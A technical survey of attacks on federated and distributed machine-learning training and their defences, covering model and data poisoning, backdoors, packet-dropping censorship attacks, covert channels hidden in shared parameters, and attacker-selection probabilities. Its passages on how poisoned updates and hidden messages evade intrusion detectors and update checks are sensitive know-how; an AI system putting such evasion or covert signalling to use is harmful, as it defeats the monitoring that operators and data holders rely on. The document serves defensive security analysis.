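# Protecting federated and distributed machine learning from attacks sent as ordinary training updates

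## How computers train a model together

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate computers. Each computer trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which proposed the method for phones. The most useful data on a phone, such as photos and everything the owner types, including passwords, is also the data people least want to upload. Federated learning is one kind of distributed training, which covers any arrangement in which several machines share the work of training, whether to keep data private or because no single machine is big enough.

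A participant is a computer or organisation that trains part of the shared model. Papers also use the terms client, worker and node. The coordinator is the central server. In federated learning, the coordinator accepts changes to its model from machines it does not control, and it cannot see the data used to compute them. A participant with permission to contribute can therefore send a harmful change.

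### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps. First, the coordinator picks some participants. If they are phones, it picks ones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. It then sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters, along with a program for training it. Each participant runs the program on its own data. The coordinator collects and combines the results, often dropping the slowest participants. Finally, it applies the combined change to the model.

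Each participant usually trains its local copy of the model by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its examples, slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the model's error on that batch, and repeats with the next batch. At the end, it subtracts the parameters it received from the ones it now has, and the list of differences is its update.

The formula that combines the updates is the aggregation rule, and the standard one is federated averaging. In the form that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, use, apart from the choice of letters, it reads:

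$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, and $w_{t+1}$ is the list after the round. $S_t$ is the set of participants whose updates the coordinator combines in that round. $\Delta_k$ is the update from participant $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that participant holds, and $N_t$ is the total held by everyone in $S_t$. The fraction $n_k/N_t$ is the participant's weight in the average. McMahan and colleagues originally averaged the finished models rather than the updates, which gives the same answer because the weights add up to one.

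Two limits on what the coordinator can see matter for security. It never sees the training examples, so it must rely on each participant's reported count, $n_k$, unless it has another way to determine that number. It also sees only the result of a participant's local training, not the individual steps. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, so they had each phone take many local steps before reporting. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with exchanging a gradient at every step.

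Suppose a model has a single parameter and ten participants hold equal amounts of data, so each participant's update has a weight of one tenth. Nine of them find that the parameter should go up, and each sends +1. The tenth sends −11. The updates sum to 9 − 11 = −2 and average −0.2, so one participant has made the parameter go down when the other nine agreed it should go up.

Any number below −9 reverses the step, like −11, and an attacker who wants the average to equal $U$ can send $10U - 9$. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for any number of parameters and any fixed non-zero weights, a single participant can make the weighted sum equal any value it chooses. The proof is one line of algebra that solves the sum for the attacker's update. It assumes the attacker knows everyone else's updates, which a real attacker often won't. But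 an attacker who only wants to wreck the model can do so without that knowledge by sending an enormous number.

Most software nonetheless provides plain averaging. Chen and colleagues listed 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities. All 14 offer federated averaging, and 11 have no security guarantee listed. Several are research simulators, so the list doesn't show what is deployed, but it fairly represents the ready-made software available to engineers.

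### Why honest updates differ

A coordinator could notice a −11 among nine +1s, and robust aggregation rules limit the influence of such outliers. But honest participants almost never agree as closely as the nine in the example.

Suppose instead that the nine honest updates are 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −4. Their average is still +1. If the tenth participant sends −4, which is identical to one of the honest updates, the overall average drops to 0.5 and the round makes half as much progress.

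This spread comes mostly from heterogeneity, meaning differences between the participants' data. Avent and colleagues sort it into several kinds. The inputs can differ, as when two people write the same word with different strokes. The mix of labels can differ, since photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia and zoos. The same label can look different from place to place, as a parked car does when it is covered in snow. The same input can also need different labels, because the most likely next word in a sentence depends on who is typing. Some participants also hold far more data than others. Real datasets probably mix all of these, but most experiments imitate only the uneven mix of labels, by dividing an ordinary dataset among participants by label.

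Let $F_k(w)$ be the average error of a model with parameters $w$ on participant $k$'s data, and let $f(w)$ be its average error on everyone's data together. Training aims to make $f$ small, but each participant can reduce only its own $F_k$. If the data were split among participants at random, every $F_k$ would match $f$ on average, and honest updates would differ only by chance. McMahan and colleagues point out that without this assumption, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily poor approximation of $f$. More local steps let each participant's model move further towards its own optimum and away from the others'.

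Differences in hardware and timing add to the spread. Chen and colleagues note that participants with different devices typically do different amounts of local training. Phones mostly qualify for training at night, while charging, so the regions with available participants change over the course of a day.

An unusual update is weak evidence of an attack. If only one participant has photographs of kangaroos, its updates will differ from everyone else's, and the model may not be able to learn what a kangaroo looks like without them.

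### Who trains together, and what they send

The original case of federated learning is a fleet of phones that send updates to a coordinator. Avent and colleagues give a typical population of one million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 chosen per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds in total. The coordinator has no stable identifier for a given phone, and that phone may never take part again.

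The best-documented example is Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that training one Japanese language model took 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. Apple has built a comparable system for Siri's speech recognition and for its keyboard.

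Google has since changed what a phone sends. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, now in production for Gboard models, phones upload their training data in encrypted form. Only approved programs can decrypt it, inside server hardware that shields the data from the operator and can prove which program it is running. The server then does all the training. Google made the change for privacy, speed and accuracy, but it also affects poisoning. A hostile phone can still supply false data, but it no longer computes an update, so it cannot send a false one such as −11.

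When institutions train a model together, there are typically between 2 and 100 of them, each with a known identity, almost always online and taking part in most rounds. They normally exchange updates too, but those that hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in the same town might, exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead. Avent and colleagues observe that an attacker who controls one participant may have an insignificant effect in a fleet of phones but an enormous one in a group like this.

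Hospitals have used such systems to train models on medical records, and banks have used them to detect fraud. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes language-model training across three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration and fine-tuning across four Department of Energy supercomputers. The best-known production systems, though, are fleets of devices, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), and systems run by institutions have received less attention.

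Some networks have no coordinator. Each participant trains for a step on its own data, exchanges parameters with the few neighbours it is linked to, and averages their parameters with its own. Each participant therefore has its own copy of the model, and the copies gradually converge. Somebody still has to decide what model to train and with which settings, so some central authority often remains.

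Developers of language models use other people's machines for a different reason. The training text is often public, but computing power is scarce, so several projects pool graphics processors (GPUs) belonging to strangers. The main limit is the speed of home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model would take about 5,000 years if participants sent every update in full over typical consumer connections. Developers have found three ways around this, and participants send something different in each.

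One way to train a model across many computers is to exchange updates rarely and in compressed form. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and anyone with enough hardware could join. Each participant made 30 local training steps per round, then compressed its update more than 146-fold before uploading it. The method is a form of federated averaging. A validator coordinates each round by scoring the submissions and choosing which ones count.

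A second way is to split the model itself into pieces. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which passes numbers called activations to the next. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and gave each contributed machine one stage. Activations travel forward from machine to machine, and gradients, which carry the corrections, travel back. Machines that hold the same stage also occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, none of which held the whole model. Pluralis, the company behind the run, lists a 13-billion-parameter run from September 2026 in *What is Agora?* and says an earlier 7.5-billion-parameter run used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. An older technique called split learning similarly divides a model between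 a participant and a server.

The third way applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around a 32-billion-parameter model. Outside contributors ran the current model on mathematics and coding problems and sent in the text it generated, and trusted central machines calculated the updates from that text. Contributors could influence the model only through the text they submitted as its output, so defending this system is very different from defending one that averages contributors' updates.

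### The vocabulary of attack

Data poisoning means corrupting the training data and then training on it normally. An attacker using model poisoning instead alters the training procedure, or the update itself, before sending the update; the −11 is the simplest possible case. Model poisoning is more powerful because an attacker who can write any update can also write the one that corrupted data would have produced. Avent and colleagues note that a defence against arbitrary updates therefore also works against poisoned data. But data poisoning requires less access, since someone who can tamper with a sensor's readings may be unable to change the training software.

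Attacks can be classified by aim as well as by method. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse in general. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The finished model calls any green car with the mark a bird but handles other pictures normally, so testing it on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal the backdoor. The trigger can also be a naturally occurring feature, such as the cars' green colour, in which case the model calls every green car a bird. Some attacks fall between these two types, such as one that makes the model worse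 for most people but not for a few.

A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything. The term comes from research on unreliable computer networks and covers accidents as well as malice. Blanchard and colleagues include stalled processes and biased data samples among the possible causes. Usage varies. Chen and colleagues, for example, use "Byzantine attack" to mean an untargeted one, although a Byzantine participant in the original sense could also plant a backdoor.

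## What network security tools see in training traffic, and what they miss

Nearly every organisation that might join a federated training run already has software that monitors its network and computers for break-ins. This software mostly checks for things that shouldn't be there, such as forbidden connections or files known to be harmful. It can miss a poisoned update because the update comes from an authorised participant and is the kind of message that participant is expected to send.

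Scarfone and Mell (2007) describe these tools in the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide is old, and by July 2022 NIST had retired a 2012 draft revision and had not begun a replacement. But Chaudhary, Rajasegarar and Pokhrel (2025) still define the guide's main categories in much the same way in *Towards Adapting Federated & Quantum Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*.

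### How intrusion detection works

Signature-based detection compares activity with patterns from known attacks. One of Scarfone and Mell's examples is a signature that matches an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe. The method works very well on known attacks, but an attacker who renames the attachment freepics2.exe gets past that signature.

Anomaly-based detection software monitors normal activity for days or weeks, builds a statistical profile of it, and raises an alert when something departs far enough from the profile. Because it doesn't rely on a list of known attacks, it can catch new ones, but it also causes many false alarms, especially where normal activity is varied or keeps changing. A large file transfer that happens once a month will look suspicious if the software never saw one while building its profile. An attacker who is already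 active during that period can evade detection, because the attack becomes part of what counts as normal. If the profile updates itself, an attacker can also evade detection by starting small and increasing the activity slowly.

Many products also check whether messages follow the rules of their protocol, a method Scarfone and Mell call stateful protocol analysis. This check can flag a username of 1,000 characters if the protocol allows 20, but it misses an attack that stays within the rules.

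Where the software runs also affects what it can detect. A network-based sensor reads traffic at a point on the network, often next to a firewall. Some sensors monitor only traffic flows, meaning which machines communicate, when, and how much data they send. Host-based detection runs on a single computer and can monitor its programs, files, logs and settings.

### One poisoned update on its way to the coordinator

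Suppose ten hospitals are training a model with one million parameters, and an administrator at one of them wants to ruin it. The administrator replaces the hospital's update with a million other numbers and lets the usual software send them.

The hospital's machine connects to the coordinator's usual address and logs in with genuine credentials. The connection is encrypted, and Scarfone and Mell say that network-based sensors cannot detect attacks inside encrypted traffic. A sensor can sometimes inspect how two machines set up the connection, which may reveal that one of them is running software with a known flaw, but in this case neither machine is.

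A flow sensor is no better at detecting a poisoned update. At four bytes per number, a million parameters take up 4 megabytes whether the update is honest or poisoned. Compression can make the size vary, but it does so for honest updates too. A poisoned update also arrives on schedule, at the end of local training. According to Scarfone and Mell, flow sensors are best at catching sudden floods of traffic and worst at small, slow attacks that use common channels and break no policy. An attack that sends one poisoned update per round is of the second kind.

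Host-based detection on the hospital's machine has a better chance of catching the attack, depending on who the attacker is and what they alter. If an outsider has installed malware that alters updates, the detection software may detect the malware or the modified training program. An attacker who is an administrator can switch the software off. If the attacker poisons the data instead, the training program runs normally on false records. The coordinator usually can't require such monitoring anyway, especially on millions of phones that belong to other people.

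The only remaining place to inspect an update is the coordinator's own machine, where it has to be decrypted before ordinary averaging. Scarfone and Mell recommend inspecting the contents of encrypted traffic before encryption or after decryption. Secure aggregation rules this out at the coordinator, which sees only the sum of the updates. Without it, a sensor can read the update, but it contains a million numbers, and no particular number is a sign of an attack. A protocol check could reject an update with the wrong number of entries or with implausibly large ones, which would stop the crudest attempts to wreck a model.

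An ordinary intrusion detector would not stop an update of −11 sent alongside nine updates of +1. The −11 is harmful only because of what the other nine participants sent, and it would have been correct if they had all sent −11 too. To judge an update, software has to compare it with the current model and the other updates, as the screening methods covered later do, but an ordinary intrusion detector has neither.

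A defender could build an anomaly profile from each hospital's past updates, but honest updates change as the model learns and new patients arrive, so false alarms are likely. If an administrator has been cheating since the first round, the profile would also treat the cheating as normal.

These conclusions are based on what the sensors inspect, not on an experiment that ran ordinary sensors on poisoned training traffic. Such an experiment would be worth doing, if only to find out how much the crude checks catch.

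### What these tools do catch

An attacker who is not already a participant must become one, often by breaking into a participant's machine. Ordinary security tools are built to catch such break-ins. They can detect repeated password guessing and scanning, in which an attacker probes many machines or services for a way in. A stolen password is harder to catch because the login is valid, but a login from an unfamiliar place or at an odd hour may stand out. Some tools also record which credentials each session used. These records help investigators later, even if nobody noticed anything at the time.

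The file that carries the update can be dangerous too. Some model file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. This is a conventional attack on the coordinator's computer, and a scanner can look for it. Accepting only formats that hold nothing but numbers is safer still.

Encryption protocols such as TLS, which protects ordinary web traffic, detect and reject messages that were altered in transit. They can't detect harmful numbers that a participant put in an update before encrypting it.

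The table gives what each kind of sensor can be expected to catch, judging by what it inspects.

| Attack | Signatures in network traffic | Anomalies in network traffic | Host-based monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for a way in | Often | Often | Sometimes |
| Use of a stolen password | Rarely | If the place, time or volume is unusual | Often, from login records |
| Malware on a participant's machine | If it is known and crosses the network unencrypted | If it makes unusual connections | Often |
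| Model file with hidden code | If the pattern is known and the file is unencrypted | Rarely | Often, by a file scan or when the code runs |
| Update altered in transit | No, but encryption software rejects it | No, but encryption software rejects it | The rejection may appear in logs |
| Selected updates dropped in transit | No | If losses are heavy or persistent | The coordinator's logs show who is missing |
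| Poisoned training data | No | No | Only if the tampering breaks a rule about file access |
| Harmful update from an authorised participant | No | No | Only if it notices altered training software |
| Hidden message in the shared model | No | No | Only if it notices altered training software |

### Attackers who only drop packets

An attacker can damage the model without sending any updates. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who controls part of the network between participants and coordinator, for example through a compromised router. The attacker can't read or change the encrypted updates but can stop some of them from arriving. They suggest that a government could use this for censorship by making a phone keyboard bad at predicting words in a minority language, since its speakers often live in one region and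 share network providers.

The attack relies on the fact that a model may learn a given subject from only a few participants. To find them, the attacker joins the training as an ordinary participant and so receives each new version of the model. The attacker also needs some examples of the target subject, $D^*$, and measures how much the model improved on them in each round:

$$g_t = \ell(w_t, D^*) - \ell(w_{t+1}, D^*)$$

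Here $\ell$ is the model's error on those examples, and $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are again the model before and after round $t$. Encryption hides which participant caused the improvement, but not who took part. The attacker therefore gives every participant seen in round $t$ the same credit, $g_t$, and averages each participant's credits over all the rounds it joined. Participants that hold the target data tend to have higher averages. After watching 30 rounds, the attacker starts blocking the participants with the highest averages, and can keep correcting the list as training continues.

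Severi and colleagues tried this on three classification tasks. In the setup shown here, 15 participants held examples of the target class, out of 100 participants in the digits task and 60 in each of the other two. The coordinator picked 10 participants per round. The figures are the final model's accuracy on the target class when traffic was encrypted.

| Task | No attack | 5 participants blocked | 10 blocked | 15 blocked |
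|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 80% | 78% | 76% | 71% |
| Pictures of clothing | 55% | 38% | 13% | 1% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Blocking five participants at random had almost no effect on the articles task, where accuracy on the target class stayed at 54%. The targeted attack did severe damage on that task but little on the digits, mostly because the attacker was better at identifying the right participants on the articles task. By round 30, the attacker had found 10 of these 15 participants on the articles task but fewer than 5 on the digits. Severi and colleagues suspect that classes in the harder tasks are more distinct, so the model gets noticeably worse at a class whenever nobody who holds examples of it takes part.

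Their best-known figure, a fall in accuracy from 87% to 17% on another class of articles, assumes unencrypted traffic, which they don't expect in practice. But encryption didn't help much in that case, since the same attack on encrypted traffic lowered accuracy to 22%.

These experiments favour the attacker because only 15 participants held any data from the target class, and it made up at least half of each one's data. If thousands of participants each held a little of it, the attacker would have to block far more of them. However, the attacker doesn't need to see the whole network. On the clothing task, an attacker who could observe only 20 of the 60 participants still cut accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value, although that run assumed a fairly favourable view of the participants holding that class.

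A network monitor can easily mistake the attack for a bad connection. Coordinators often discard the slowest updates, so a few missing ones look normal. An attacker could probably get the same result by delaying updates until the coordinator discards them, though Severi and colleagues tested only dropping. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the attack either, because it fell by only about 1% on average when traffic was encrypted. A coordinator would do better to record which participants repeatedly fail to report and to test the model separately on each group it is supposed to serve.

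Severi and colleagues also propose a defence that uses the attacker's own method. The coordinator identifies the participants that contribute most to the class at risk and picks them twice as often. On one class of articles, the attack cut accuracy from 54% to 12%, and the defence raised it to 84%. Accuracy still reached 81% with secure aggregation, which leaves the coordinator knowing no more than the attacker. But the coordinator has to know which class needs protection and have examples of it. Some of the participants that hold the class must also still be able to communicate with the coordinator, because picking blocked participants more often has no effect.

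Picking useful participants more often works poorly as a defence if the attacker also controls some participants and uses them to poison the model. Against this combined attack, accuracy on that class of articles was just 1%. Adding a limit on the size of each update raised accuracy to 79%. Even with such a limit, blocking participants and poisoning the model can reinforce each other. On the digits task with unencrypted traffic, where accuracy was normally 80%, blocking seven participants reduced it to 59%, poisoning through seven reduced it to 66%, and doing both reduced it to 40%.

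### Hidden messages in the shared model

Poisoning can also carry a message from one participant to another. For example, malware on a hospital computer might find patient records but have no obvious way to send them out, because it can reach only the trusted training server. But every participant receives the shared model, so if the malware can change the model slightly, an accomplice who has joined the training can read the change.

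Costa, Pinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Covert Channel Attack to Federated Learning Systems*, showed how a participant can send hidden messages through the shared model by poisoning only its own training data. Their example uses a model that recognises handwritten digits. Because the right half of an 8 looks like a 3, the receiver takes a picture of an 8 and erases it from the left until the model is about to switch its answer from 8 to 3. Sender and receiver agree in advance on this picture and on a fixed number of training rounds for each bit. To send a 1, the sender trains on the picture with the opposite label until the shared model changes its answer. To send a 0, the sender keeps the answer the same. The receiver runs the model on the picture at the start and end of those rounds and compares the answers.

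This channel is very slow because each picture carries one bit per group of rounds, and each group must be long enough for the coordinator to pick the sender at least once. Several pictures could carry bits in parallel, but they might interfere with each other. Costa and colleagues illustrate the transmission of ten bits and leave measuring the channel's performance to later work.

Liang and Wang (2023), in *Covert Communication Based on the Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, sent much more data by writing into the parameters directly. Sender and receiver agree on a set of parameters, one per bit. The sender sets its local copy of each parameter to a positive value for a 1 or a negative value for a 0, and trains the rest of the model normally. Averaging with everyone else's parameters weakens the signal, so the sender repeats it for many rounds. The receiver averages each parameter's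 values over those rounds and checks whether the result is above or below zero.

With 20 participants and 40 rounds per batch of bits, Liang and Wang sent a 120-bit text through 60 parameters in 80 rounds. With a larger model, they used 2,250 parameters to send an 11,040-bit picture in 200 rounds, or about 55 bits per round. The picture is just under 1.4 kilobytes, which is far smaller than a medical scan but more than enough for a password or an encryption key. They calculate that a sender using 2,000 parameters could pass 200,000 bits in 100 rounds if each bit needed only one round, but they did not test this.

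The rate is limited mainly by the number of participants. If 50 participants count equally, the sender supplies only a fiftieth of each average. Liang and Wang found that the signal grew steadily weaker as they went from 10 participants to 50. The sender can compensate by repeating each bit for longer, recruiting more senders, or using more parameters, though using too many degrades the model. Random noise was less of an obstacle, and the method still performed well at what Liang and Wang call a 50% noise level. A phone that is picked only once could hardly keep up a signal for 40 rounds, so this kind of leak is a more serious worry for small groups of institutions that take part in every round.

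Other researchers have found different ways to get hidden messages through the averaging. *FedComm* (2022) delivers messages of thousands of bits before training is complete, and *FL-Talk* spreads the message across the frequency spectrum of the sender's parameters. Hidden channels can also be used for defense. *Gradient Whispering in Decentralized Federated Learning*, by Liang, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the pair above), proposes one to protect participants in a network with no coordinator.

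Conventional hidden channels put their data in packet headers or packet timing, where traffic inspection can find it. Schemes that hide data in training updates send ordinary packets. Costa and colleagues, and Liang and Wang, both conclude that traffic inspection would miss their messages. This is reasonable, since only the values of a few parameters are unusual, but neither team ran a sensor to check.

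Liang and Wang tested some checks on the updates themselves and found that the sender's model was about the same size as the honest ones, pointed in nearly the same direction and was about as accurate. They suggest that the coordinator could record how every parameter from every participant changes over time. They say this seems to work but is less practical because of the computation it requires.

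### Intrusion detectors trained by federated learning

Most papers on federated learning and intrusion detection use federated learning to build an intrusion detector, which is a different subject from protecting federated training itself. In these papers, several organisations train a shared model to recognise attacks, each using records of its own network traffic. Chaudhary and colleagues survey this work.

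A high score in such a paper measures how well the finished model sorts network traffic, not whether anyone could have poisoned the training. Participants can attack a federated intrusion detector in the same ways they can attack any other federated model.

A network attack detector trained by federated learning can itself be poisoned. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) simulated three participants and had one of them reverse the labels on up to 60% of its training examples, marking attacks as harmless and harmless traffic as attacks. The shared detector stayed at least 99.94% accurate. The accuracy of the attacker's own model fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, so a coordinator that tests each participant's model separately could detect the attacker.

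This result offers limited reassurance. The participants trained decision trees, and the shared detector took a majority vote among all of them, so 200 honest trees outvoted 100 poisoned ones. Muallem and colleagues plan to test federated averaging, which has no such vote, and expect it to do worse. The results also come from a single simulation.

In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) studied averaging in a simulated network of vehicles with no coordinator. The vehicles learned to recognise floods of malicious messages, and the attacker planted a backdoor that made the detector accept any message giving a certain position. When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning a tenth of its data let through 94% of the malicious messages that gave that position. When the 94 vehicles that held data trained together,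 poisoning 10 of them let through only a little over 20%, and the attacker had to poison 70 to reach 90%.

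## Estimating how much of the training an attacker can control

Network tools won't stop a harmful update from an authorised participant, so a defender needs to estimate how many participants an attacker could control and how often they would take part. These estimates belong in a threat model, which is a written set of assumptions about an attacker. For a shared model, it should cover the attacker's goal and knowledge, how many participants the attacker controls, how likely they are to be selected, and what access the attacker has to each machine. The table gives two examples.

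| Assumption | Phone keyboard | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make word suggestions worse for everyone | Plant a backdoor that hides a disease in marked scans |
| Knowledge | The current model, but only when one of the attacker's phones takes part | The current model in every round |
| Number of participants | 0.01% of phones | One hospital |
| Selection | Random, at most once every six days per phone | Every round |
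| Access | The whole phone | Training data only |

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider only two kinds of untargeted attacker realistic. One corrupts the data on some devices before training starts and never sees the model. The other breaks into the devices, reads every model they receive and sends any update it likes. Because breaking in is harder, they assume that this second attacker controls at most 0.01% of the devices in a large fleet, compared with 0.1% for the first. Both limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, and nobody has checked them by counting compromised phones.

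Shejwalkar and colleagues give an example of an update that no poisoned data could produce. If a model contains the function max(x, y), the function's gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training example can make it −11.

Some published attacks also assume that the attacker can read honest participants' updates before sending its own. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical, partly because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest participant and might miss the deadline.

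### How often the coordinator picks an attacker

Suppose an attacker controls 10 of 100 participants and the coordinator draws 10 at random for each round. The average round then includes one malicious participant, but the number varies. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the exact probability of drawing $i$ malicious participants. With $N$ participants, $m$ of them malicious, and $s$ drawn per round, it is:

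$$P(i) = \frac{\binom{m}{i}\binom{N-m}{s-i}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to pick $i$ malicious and $s-i$ honest participants, and the denominator counts all possible draws. In the example, a round has a 33% chance of including no malicious participants, so it has a 67% chance of including at least one. The table applies the formula to other numbers of malicious participants.

| Malicious participants out of 100 | At least 1 in a given round | At least 4 in a given round | At least 4 in some round out of 500 |
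|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.03% | 12% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% | 98% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% | Nearly 100% |
| 69 | Nearly 100% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Chen and colleagues use the same set-up to argue that published experiments make attackers too powerful, since many put a fixed number of attackers in every round. They calculate that an attacker would have to compromise 71 participants to have a 99% probability of getting at least four into a round. That figure is correct if the coordinator can draw the same participant twice in one round. If it draws ten different participants, the number is 69.

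Few attackers need four participants in nearly every round, though. An attacker with 10 compromised participants gets four or more of them into about 4 out of 500 rounds, which may be enough if a single bad round does lasting damage.

Chen and colleagues also call an attack lasting five rounds in a row "almost impossible", because 0.1 to the fifth power is one in 100,000. But this is the chance of drawing one particular participant in five given rounds. An attacker who controls ten participants can attack in any round that draws at least one of them. The chance of this happening in all five given rounds is $0.6695^5$, or about 13%, and such a run is almost certain to occur at some point in 500 rounds.

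Robust aggregation generally requires honest participants to outnumber malicious ones in every round, so rare exceptions also matter. In the example, malicious participants have a 0.07% chance of making up at least half of any given round, but a 29% chance of doing so at least once in 500 rounds.

A coordinator can reduce that risk by drawing more participants. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a number that is large enough. If a fraction $q$ of all participants is malicious and training lasts $T$ rounds, malicious participants stay below half in every round with probability at least $p$ when the coordinator draws at least

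$$s = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln\left(4T/(1-p)\right)}{\ln\left(1/(4q(1-q))\right)} \right\rceil + 2$$

participants per round, or everyone if there are fewer than that. For 15 malicious participants out of 150, 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the answer is 26. The formula is cautious. With 30 malicious participants out of 150 it asks for 57, whereas in Allouah and colleagues' experiment training failed only when the coordinator drew fewer than 30.

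Larger rounds make plain averaging more vulnerable, because they are more likely to include an attacker and a single enormous update can ruin the average. If an attacker controls 0.01% of phones, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is 0.5% with 50 phones and 48% with 6,500, the size Google used for Gboard.

### When some participants get picked more often

These sums assume that every participant is equally likely to take part. But an attacker can keep its phones idle, charging and on wi-fi all day, so that they always qualify. Maric and Abbas give the expected malicious share of a round when malicious participants are available with probability $a_m$ and honest ones with probability $a_h$:

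$$\frac{m\,a_m}{m\,a_m + (N-m)\,a_h}$$

If the attacker's ten participants are available three times as often as the other 90, they make up 25% of an average round instead of 10%. An attacker can increase this share further by joining only when few others are available.

The Gboard records suggest that this would work to some extent. Daly and colleagues report that, in the older system, phones were more likely to take part if they were available more often, or at times when few others were. Of the 35.5 million phones available during the Japanese run, 20.5 million never received any work.

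Google limited how often a phone could contribute. In an English-language run, phones had to wait at least 144 hours between contributions, so none could take part more than 8 times in the first 5,000 rounds. The newer system, which collects encrypted data before training begins, uses every phone's upload equally often, so an attacker gains nothing by staying available all day once its upload is in.

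Some coordinators prefer to select participants with fast machines or good data. *Lotto* (2024), which studies how to protect selection from a dishonest coordinator, points out that dishonest participants can get selected more often by reporting false measurements. They can also buy faster machines or collect better data, which is harder to detect because the measurements are true.

### The case that production systems are robust

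Most studies of untargeted attacks before 2021 assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that this was absurd for a large network of devices. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

They also argued that even a much smaller attack would be expensive. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their security restrictions, rent a network of compromised phones, or hide malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the target app, when those engineers could be stealing bank logins instead. An insider at the app's developer could reach far more phones, but would probably control the coordinator as well.

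To test smaller attacks, they simulated training on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They divided it among 34,000 participants and drew 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. Each attacker who poisoned data mislabeled 20,000 examples and trained on them, while an honest participant trained on about 20 examples. Attackers who poisoned the model trained it to make more errors, then multiplied their update by an enormous number, such as $10^{20}$.

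The paper's introduction reports that, with plain averaging, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of participants poisoned their data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% poisoned the model. Its results section instead reports a starting accuracy of 82.3%, with a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and about 2 points from model poisoning, so the two sections also differ on which attack did more damage.

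Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in production, mainly because most rounds include no attacker. The fall to 73.4% doesn't support this. It is larger than the fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% that they elsewhere call significant for a production system, and it took only three or four attackers (0.01% of 34,000 participants).

The smaller loss of 2 points isn't much more reassuring, because it compares the best accuracy the model reached in any round, with and without the attack. According to the paper, a model trained with plain averaging learns nothing more once the coordinator selects one model-poisoning participant. The reported accuracy under attack is therefore roughly what the model had reached before that first selection. A coordinator could recover that model only if it had saved a copy and noticed the damage.

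With three attackers, the chance that at least one is selected in 500 rounds is 89%, so most runs would end with a ruined model unless the coordinator intervened. If rounds were as large as Gboard's and attackers made up the same share of clients, at least one would be selected almost immediately.

In the experiments, untargeted attacks by realistic numbers of participants reduced accuracy by at most 1 point when the coordinator limited the size of each update. The study did not test backdoors.

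*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google had trained more than thirty Gboard language models with a privacy method that limits the size of each update and adds noise, rather than with plain averaging. However, the paper describes the size limit as a local step, so an attacker who controls the whole phone could evade it unless the coordinator also enforces the limit.

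The cost argument is weaker for a model that trains on only part of the fleet. The Japanese run included 35.5 million phones, so 0.01% would be 3,550 phones, which would cost about $89,000 at $25 each. An attacker would also have to pay engineers and make the phones pass as ordinary Japanese users' phones. The expense and effort may deter a criminal who could earn more from bank fraud, but not necessarily a government that wants to censor a language.

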